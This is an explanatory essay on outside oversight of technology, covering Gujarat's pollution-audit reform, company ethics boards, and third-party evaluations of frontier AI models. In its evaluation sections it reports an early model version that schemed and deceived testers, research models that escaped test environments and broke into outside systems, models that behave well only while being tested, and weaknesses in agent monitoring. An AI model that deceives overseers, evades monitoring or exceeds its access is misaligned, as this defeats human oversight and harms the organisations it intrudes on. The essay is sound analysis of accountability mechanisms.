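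Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they described both numbers as tentative. The trial also cannot show how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every factory under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues thought each rule depended on the others. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could still invent readings, and one who faced checks but needed the factory's business would still have reason to be lenient.

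In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state, using software so that neither the auditor nor the regulator could choose who audits whom. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required checks on auditors' work. Factories now pay a fixed price for their audits, whereas research funds paid for the trial. India's national government included random assignment in rules it issued in August 2025 (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still damage the auditors' credibility.

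The policy's spread does not prove that the improvement lasted. The trial covered two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

Certifying inspectors is not enough to make their reports accurate. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compared inspection systems in fields such as finance, transport and health care, found that inspectors were accredited in every system where the inspected company chose and paid them. Gujarat also accredited its auditors, required regular renewals and limited how long an auditor could serve one factory, but auditors still misreported more than a quarter of the readings. An AI regulator that licensed assessors but let developers choose among them would be copying the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

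But AI assessments may have less room to improve. Gujarat's auditors often earned too little to do the work and made up numbers. Nothing comparable is known about the main AI assessors, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic while depending on it for access. If assessors mostly soften their wording or choose gentler tests, changing who pays them would probably help, but it is unlikely to reduce the number of false findings by 80 percent.

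An assessor's work is also harder to check without a settled standard. In Gujarat, the legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a college could put its own instrument in the same chimney ten days later to check the assessor's reading. But two competent teams can examine the same AI model and honestly disagree about whether it is dangerous.

A second team could check some parts of an assessment, as in Gujarat, by rerunning the same test on the same version of a model or looking in the logs to confirm that a monitoring system was running. But on questions of judgement, a bonus for agreeing with the second team would be a bad idea, because an assessor who had noticed something unusual would earn more by leaving it out and writing what other assessors were likely to say.

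There are also far fewer AI assessors than pollution auditors. Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. Only a few organisations can test whether a model is trying to deceive its developer. Random assignment can work with a short list, since an assessor on a list of four would get about a quarter of the jobs no matter how harsh its last report was. Random assignment fails if the developer can object to assessors until only one is left, or if only one organisation has the necessary skill.

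Conflicts of interest would shorten the list further. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. Drawing names at random does not help if the chosen expert would lose money from a bad report, or gain from one about a competitor. Shareholders would have to sell their shares or stay off the list for those companies.

Assessors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could measure a chimney without knowing much about the factory's management. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in fields with this problem. Drawing an assessor at random every two or three years would allow time to learn the systems while still preventing the developer from choosing the next assessor. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could take the colleges' role of providing a second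 opinion, because it does not compete with assessors for the same work.

The biggest difference between the Gujarat trial and AI assessment is access. A Gujarat factory that failed to submit an audit could be closed and lose its water and electricity, but only 70 to 74 percent of the factories in the trial submitted a report in the first year, though some of the others had closed or said the rule did not apply to them. AI developers mostly decide whom to admit and what to show them. If a lottery picked an assessor that a developer disliked, the developer could withhold important records. Paying assessors from a central fund, as several people have proposed for AI, would not change that.

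The new rules in Gujarat also set auditors' pay high enough for them to do the job properly. AI assessors often need time and computing power as much as money. A team given six weeks and a few models may report honestly and still miss a fault that would take three months to find.

Even accurate reports might not change a developer's behaviour. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their power, while factories slightly over the limit had little to fear and hardly improved. An AI developer with a bad report may worry about its reputation or customers. That could be enough to make it carry out an easy fix, but is less likely to make it delay a major release while competitors go ahead.

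## What happened to ethics boards and expert councils

Unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, who had a regulator's backing, ethics advisers usually have only their arguments and reputations. Some companies have still followed their advice, at least for a while.

### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of outsiders to advise it on difficult questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), named eight members, including the economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, said the council would have no set agenda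 and no veto, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

Critics immediately objected to two of the members. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google had adopted its AI principles after employees protested its work on drone footage for the US military. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter calling for her removal over what they described as her hostility to transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Acquisti withdrew from the council. On April 4, Google ended it and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

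The council had published no advice, so nobody can tell whether Google would have listened to it. The episode is better evidence about how to choose members. Google had a reasonable argument for wanting a range of political views on a body that would discuss technology's effects on society. But advisers without formal power need credibility, and many of the employees whose work they were to discuss had rejected one of them before the first meeting.

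### Axon and face matching

Axon, an American company, makes Tasers and is the main US supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board, which could give advice but had no power to approve products. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists 11 members with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, policing and civil rights. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested and approved others. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined, some because they would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In an open letter, 42 groups urged the board to rule out live face recognition on body cameras.

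Axon's ethics board had fairly good working conditions. A member who attended both full meetings that year could receive $15,000, and Axon paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a nonprofit at New York University's law school, to staff the board. Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with members before launching them. Members had to keep a product secret during development but could discuss it once it was public. By June 2019 Axon had answered all of the members' requests for information.

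The board advised Axon not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people. The technology made more mistakes with women than with men, and with people of colour than with white people. The board left open the possibility of developing it later if it became far more accurate and worked equally well across groups, and if there was an open democratic process wherever police proposed to use it. The board supported simpler software that finds faces so that police can blur them before releasing footage.

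Axon accepted the advice on June 27, 2019, the day the report came out. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" (quoted in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment*, 2019).

This is the clearest case of a company following its ethics board, though Axon gave up little at the time. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. Civil rights groups had demanded the same thing a year earlier, and public opposition was pushing other technology companies in the same direction. The board's members later listed another success, in which Axon may have given up more. They said it had withdrawn a new tool for collecting data from social media.

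### The Taser drone

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. Members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need.

Then a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, less than ten days later, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, where AI surveillance would help activate them. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

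Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on June 6. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Only eight people had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it. That person must have objected more to the scale of the new plan or the way Axon announced it than to the basic idea of a Taser drone.

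Axon paused the project. According to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith said it was unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. He had a point, since they could no longer improve the plan after resigning, but he had announced it before asking them about it.

Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. In 2023 it said it saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It told The Markup that September that it was still studying Taser drones but had none for sale. The Markup also found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. An Axon executive headed the board's replacement, an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews a limited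 number of early-stage products each year. Axon has published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023.

### Face recognition returns

Axon kept researching face recognition in the laboratory after 2019. In December 2025 it began a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada, which Axon (2025) described as "early-stage field research", not a launch. About 50 officers wore cameras that could detect some 7,000 people on two watch lists. The officers did not learn of matches, which staff analysed later at the station.

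The trial can be judged against the conditions the old board set. Smith says the technology has become much more accurate. But Axon told the Associated Press (*AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*) that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman wants Axon to publish its evaluations. A trial in which officers never see the matches is a fairly safe way to find out whether the technology meets the accuracy conditions, provided outsiders can see the results.

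The board's condition about democratic process was met less well. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day the trial was announced and said her approval was needed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The city's police commission had no objections. The privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). By then the trial had run, and an outage had stopped the matching for a week of it.

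When Axon (2026) announced its newest camera, the Body 5, in October, it did not list face recognition among the features, but it said the camera had 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and could run AI tools that do not exist yet. Axon followed the board's advice for more than six years before testing face matching on the street, including three and a half years after most of the board had resigned.

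### OpenAI's council and its clinicians

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of eight experts in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*. They came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and their job was to advise OpenAI, pose questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI had already written in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

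Some of the experts' advice seems to have made it into OpenAI's products. OpenAI had consulted many of them informally while developing parental controls. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it said it was working closely with the council and a network of physicians as it prepared a feature that lets adults designate a trusted contact. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and they do not show what it would have built without the advice.

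The council's best-known advice concerned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan on X hours after the company introduced the council. All eight members opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the adult mode. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

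OpenAI kept working on adult mode. At one point its age check was classifying about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate about 12 million of them could have gained access. In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming. It wanted to focus on other products and also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

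The council may have contributed to the delay, since its warning about minors concerned the same weakness as the failing age check. But the faulty age check and OpenAI's other priorities were reason enough to wait, even without the council's advice. If OpenAI fixes the age check and launches the feature, it will have rejected the council's objection about emotional dependence, which better age checks would not address.

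OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than 170 clinicians had helped improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Some wrote ideal answers, and some graded the model's. By their grading, an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers than the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on what a good answer was only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

The clinicians do the same work as raters, and it can change a model without anyone having to persuade an executive. But OpenAI decides which questions they work on. A psychiatrist who writes a better reply to a suicidal user has no say over whether ChatGPT should also offer that user erotica. The council was asked for its views on that question but had no direct way to change the product.

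### Anthropic's consultations on values

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long document, which it calls a constitution, that describes the character and values it wants them to have. The philosopher Amanda Askell and other employees wrote it in consultation with outside experts, according to Business Report (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders from churches, universities and business to a two-day meeting. They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk, and whether an AI could be a "child of God", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*.

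Anthropic said in May that philosophers, clergy, lawyers, psychologists and others have done extensive work on the questions its constitution raises. The ethicist Brian Green told Scientific American that the company was "looking for what works" and might test whether ideas from religion improved Claude's behaviour. Participants quoted in the press thought Anthropic's interest was genuine. Others doubted that consulting religious leaders would make the company more accountable.

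Such conversations could have a large effect, because a single sentence in the constitution can influence how Claude answers millions of people. Any effect is very hard to trace, because the participants took no vote and made no joint recommendation that Anthropic could publicly accept or reject, and none of these accounts links the meeting to a particular change in the text. Anthropic could make its consultations easier to assess by publishing the suggestions it received and its reasons for adopting or rejecting them. Participants who did not want to appear to endorse the product could stay anonymous.

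### Research ethics committees and data workers

Unlike company advisers, university ethics committees can stop a study from starting. In the United States, many studies of people need approval from such a committee, called an institutional review board. But the committees often decide that data workers fall outside their remit.

US rules define a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Suppose a researcher pays people to mark the nouns and verbs in a thousand sentences and trains a model on the results. The researcher has interacted with the workers and used their work, but the information is about the sentences. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) argues that such workers are best understood as extra labour for the research team.

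Universities differ in how they read the rule. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) quotes guidance from the University of Washington that asking people what they think about something, or how they do it, usually produces information about them. Under other guidance, annotating text to train a model does not involve human subjects, but studying how people annotate might. A rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers might or might not count as a human subject, because the researcher is asking what the rater thinks but mainly wants to learn about the answers.

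The rule can treat two people doing nearly identical work differently. Das and colleagues tested blurred images and measured how the workers felt afterwards, which is clearly information about the workers. But an ethics committee may never review the work of someone who labels the same violent images to train a filter.

No independent body has to check whether that second person was adequately warned, whether they can stop without losing pay, or who can see their personal data. Most commercial labelling would go unreviewed anyway, since the US rules mainly cover federally funded research, though many universities apply them more widely.

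Sending every labelling task to an ethics committee would be excessive. Most tasks are harmless, and employment law handles disputes over wages or dismissal better than a committee set up to protect people in experiments. The gap in protection is most serious for independent contractors, who may not be covered as either research subjects or employees. A sensible compromise would be to require review only when the material is disturbing or the task collects sensitive information about the worker.

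### Stanford's review of grant proposals

US rules also tell ethics committees to ignore the possible long-term effects on society of applying what a study discovers. A committee can therefore approve a surveillance project because its volunteers are safe, without asking what the software will do to everyone else. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. *ESR* (2021) describes how it works:

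1. Researchers who apply for a grant from the university's AI institute add a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they plan to reduce them.
2. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may ask for changes or a discussion.
3. The institute releases the money only after the researchers have completed the process.

In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. People may exaggerate the value of a process their funding depends on, so their answers are weak evidence that the review improved the research. But the review happens at a good time, because a proposal is much easier to change than a finished system. A funder could use the same process to ask how a project will treat its data workers.

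Conferences review ethics much later. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). In 2023, ICLR, another AI conference, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. The threat of rejection may make researchers more careful next time, but by the time a reviewer sees a paper, any harm to the people who labelled its data has already happened.

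### Which design features go with influence

| Body | Formal power | Publication | Access to plans | Best evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | No veto | Google planned a summary | Promised | None |
| Axon's board, 2019 | Advice only | Wrote its own report | Early and detailed | Axon agreed not to develop face matching |
| Axon's board, 2022 | Advice only | Had begun a report | Early for the small trial, none for the school plan | Axon paused the drone after nine members resigned |
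| OpenAI's council | Advice only | The press revealed its advice on adult mode | Consulted on some features | Parental controls, by OpenAI's account |
| Stanford's review | Funding waits for the process | Study of the first year | Before research begins | 58 percent of surveyed researchers reported an influence |

The two rows for Axon are the most useful comparison because so much stayed the same. In both years Smith ran the company, and the board had staff, written principles and the right to publish. Axon followed the board's advice in 2019, but in 2022 it announced a much bigger version of what the board had just voted against, so these conditions were not enough to secure the board's influence.

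How much the company wanted the product is a better explanation. Axon had nobody building face matching in 2019, but Smith had been promoting Taser drones for years. In his 2019 book, he imagined a drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. OpenAI's council faced a similar difficulty. Altman had publicly promised adult mode and suggested that it would help growth and revenue, so any adviser who objected would be asking him to back down in public.

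Early access to plans probably helps. Axon's board thought it essential to see products before design began, while changes were still easy to make. But early access only helps with the plans advisers see, and the board's members had studied a different drone from the one Smith announced.

Publication helped less directly. The 8-to-4 vote did not stop Smith, but he paused the project after nine people resigned and publicly explained why. The threat of a public resignation may be the strongest power unpaid or modestly paid advisers have. They can use it only once, though, and within months Axon replaced its advisers with a less independent council.

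The effects of pay and term length are harder to assess. Axon paid members enough to compensate them for their time, but nine were still willing to give up the money. Google's members were due to serve for less than a year, but their council collapsed too soon for that to matter. None of the company bodies had a binding vote, so it is unclear from these cases whether one would work. Stanford's panel comes closest to having one, but its job is easier because a university can withhold a grant without losing customers to a rival.

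### The case for private advice

Companies have a good argument for taking advice in private. Early plans are the easiest to change, but companies are unlikely to show them to outsiders if the plans may appear in the press the next day. Axon's board accepted this argument, and its members thought their limited non-disclosure agreements had encouraged open conversation with Axon's staff without stopping the members from criticising the company in public.

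A veto could make a company more secretive. If Axon's board could have blocked products, Smith would have had a reason to show it fewer of them, or to describe them as ordinary updates. Advisers also do not speak for the public. Axon's board members said they did not represent everyone the company's products affected, and it is not obvious that 12 people selected by a company should decide what police forces may buy. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop", because society decides what to forbid through law.

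A company has much less need for privacy once its product is on sale, because competitors can already see it. The company could then publish what its advisers recommended and why it disagreed. Axon's 2019 rule let board members speak freely about products that had become public, which protected the company's plans without hiding the board's advice forever.

The best-known cases are probably worse than average, because nine resignations make news and a manager quietly dropping a bad idea after a meeting does not. Axon's non-disclosure agreements strengthened this bias, because board members could not discuss products that never reached production, including any dangerous ones they had talked Axon out of. Companies can also exploit that silence by hinting at successes that nobody can check. They could reduce the doubt by publishing each year how many plans their advisers opposed and how many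 of those they changed or dropped, without naming the products.

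## Whether outside evaluations changed what was released

Ethics advisers mostly give their advice in private, so nobody can count how often companies follow it. Outside tests of AI models leave a better record because many assessors publish their results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, uses that record to estimate how often developers act on unfavourable results.

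### How often developers respond

Casper and colleagues gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of the reports' 1,120 separate findings as adverse. To count as adverse, a finding had to come from a test of an identifiable model or developer and concern a possible hazard under developers' published safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

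A company's response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific mitigation and explicitly linked it to the evaluation. The mitigation could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, but it had to be proportionate to the risk. Companies met this standard for 25 of the 179 findings (14 percent). Casper and colleagues found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 percent), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

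Judging developers by their own frameworks is fair to them, and setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to pick convenient examples. Casper already had a view on the subject, however. In January, he and his co-authors argued in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time.

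The study's main limit is that it cannot detect fixes that developers kept private. If an assessor told a developer that its chatbot gave dangerous answers in a rarely used language, and the developer retrained the model within a week without mentioning it, the study would count this as a finding without a response. If developers had privately fixed half of the 154 findings without a recorded response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent. The share they ignored could be anything from zero to 86 percent.

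Developers probably publicise many, but not all, of the fixes they make after outside evaluations, because they like to be seen fixing things. A detailed notice can show attackers where to look, or give a claimant's lawyer an admission to use. Some findings may also concern an old model that the developer was about to withdraw anyway.

The study also misses findings that never became public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes "exit clauses", which let a developer block publication of an embedded assessment. The public then learns only that a review took place, not whether it found a serious fault or whether the developer fixed it.

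Outside tests are also a minority of the evidence that developers cite when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68 percent of them internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

### From no response to refusal

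An evaluation can affect a release to different degrees. From the smallest change to the largest, the developer may make no visible response; disclose the finding or correct what it has said about a risk; fix the model or its safeguards; delay the release; or refuse to release the model at all. This scale measures how far the developer changed its plans, which can differ from how much safer people became, since a fix that takes a day may protect more people than a month's delay.

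METR (2026) is an example of disclosure. In May it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions not detailed enough. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

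METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to cover the expected changes. Opus 4.6 was already out, so the review could improve Anthropic's justification for the release but not affect the release itself.

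Testing by government institutes has led AI companies to fix weaknesses in their systems. The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses from the institute and had strengthened its safeguards in response. The institute's American counterpart found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, though the product was already on sale. Anthropic said the two institutes had found a general way around its safeguards, which led it to redesign them rather than just block that attack.

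These accounts come from the developers, who had good reason to publicise a successful collaboration. But the accounts include the name of the institute, the kind of fault and the response, which are the details Casper and colleagues were looking for.

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to the public or inside the company. This is the strongest advice from any assessor whose case is well documented. Apollo had tested this version for scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding this from the people in charge. Apollo advised against release because the version deceived people so often in the test scenarios. Anthropic published the advice in the system card when it released Claude Opus 4 that May.

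This case fits best as a fix combined with disclosure. Anthropic did not sell the version that Apollo tested, but that alone does not make it a refusal, because developers produce many versions of a model during training and never intend to sell most of them. Anthropic said this version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a problem it had not yet fixed when Apollo received the model, and that the final version behaved much better in similar tests. Anthropic would probably have made the fix without Apollo's evaluation. Apollo's published findings covered only the early version, so the claim of improvement rests on Anthropic's own tests.

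Apollo's advice still had some value. Anthropic could have left it out of the system card, and readers would then have known much less about how a version of the model behaved shortly before release. The advice also set a precedent, because an assessor advised a major developer against a release and kept working in the field.

It is less clear whether outside testing changed OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring system for three weeks and found vulnerabilities in it as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

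| Case | Place on the scale | Reason for caution about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 report | Disclosure | The model was already out |
| Apollo Research on early Claude Opus 4 | Disclosure and fix | Anthropic would probably have fixed the problem anyway |
| UK institute on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Fix | Other testers were looking for similar weaknesses |
| US center on ChatGPT Agent | Fix | The fix came after release |
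| SecureBio on an early GPT-6.2 Astra | Fix | Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Fix, by OpenAI's account | Nobody outside has verified it |

None of these cases reaches the top two levels. This may be because developers rarely need to delay a release when they can fix the fault in time. Delays are also hard to see, since companies seldom announce release dates and can have several reasons for missing one, as OpenAI did with its adult mode. The public might never hear about it if the US government blocked a model. The government has a framework for deciding which frontier models can be released, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knows what is in it.

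Assessors also have little power to insist on changes. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that safety testing depends on companies choosing to cooperate. An assessor that pushes for a delay therefore risks losing access to the next model.

Developers could reply that outside assessments were never meant to delay releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them as a way to confirm a company's safety claims, add an independent method and supply missing expertise. OpenAI uses outsiders partly to review its methods, which may improve later tests without changing the current model. On this view, an evaluation that confirms a model is safe enough has served its purpose.

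METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, before its release in November 2025 and published a summary (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through the routes it had examined. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a worse result would have stopped the release.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. Testing one finished model could not have answered either question. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny. They put in about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and roughly nine times as much work as METR's trial there in March.

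METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR called its access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic even showed it forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders would have found the result very useful, because a company's use of computing power is a better guide to its priorities than its public statements.

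Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result.

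The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At the old pace, Anthropic's progress over the past year would have taken about 13 months at the low end of that range and nearly three years at the high end.

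Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make later progress look faster than it was.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. By that estimate, if the overall rate doubled, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the most important. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

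The interviews and internal polls help explain why the overall speed-up is so much smaller than the one people feel in their own work. Staff who answered informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now try many more of them. But an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

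Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of what might slow Anthropic down, and forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. That may be right, but readers can't check it, and METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

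### An early warning

Anthropic had published an estimate in August that, according to Brinsa, put the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

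Anthropic's statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it gave a misleading impression of precision. No method available to Anthropic or METR can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, because reasonable changes to the analysis produce answers ranging from 1.1 to 2.9.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be reached before the risk becomes high. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

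Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the framework, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercial secrets.

As an immediate result, the public learned that an independent team considered Anthropic's August statement too reassuring, and a senior person at the company largely agreed with the team's conclusions. METR could not have achieved this gain without seeing the private report.

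But METR did not publish its findings until November 5, 113 days after the date of the models it was judging. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in more than seven months. A finding about July's models has limited value in November if the company is already using newer ones internally.

### Whether access is enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared shortly after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators inside. The argument in its title applies well to METR's assessment. METR saw a great deal, but the public mainly received a benchmark analysis with a wide range and the opinion of a team it may or may not trust. A developer can also point to the evaluators in its offices as a sign of openness, whatever they find. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns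 that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

The assessors reply that tests of a finished model come too late, and that a model that recognises them may behave well only until its release. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants deeper access, including to models' internal workings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that research models got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Holz, in the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

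The assessors are right that early access matters. Nearly everything METR learned about Anthropic's speed came from records that no customer could have seen, and some of the most serious recent incidents involved models that were not on sale. But early access does not guarantee prompt action. The assessor was at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and the public still had to wait until November.

Brookings' point is strongest for estimates like METR's, which depend on many debatable choices. Giving evaluators more access would not help readers check such an estimate unless more of the evidence were also published.

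Some critics think outside evaluation is a mistake. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. A developer should have to show that its model is safe, but once outsiders are testing it, people start to expect the outsiders to show that it is dangerous. The UK institute, AISI, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science is too young to certify any system as safe. A model that passes AISI's tests may therefore get more credit than it deserves.

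METR's review of the February report is a partial answer, because METR put the burden of proof on Anthropic and found that its evidence fell short. But METR still accepted the report's conclusion, partly because there were no public reports of the model automating research in an important field. A critic could fairly say that this was too lenient with Anthropic. METR could answer that it would have been dishonest to pretend to be more worried than it was, and that it had at least told readers exactly which argument had failed.

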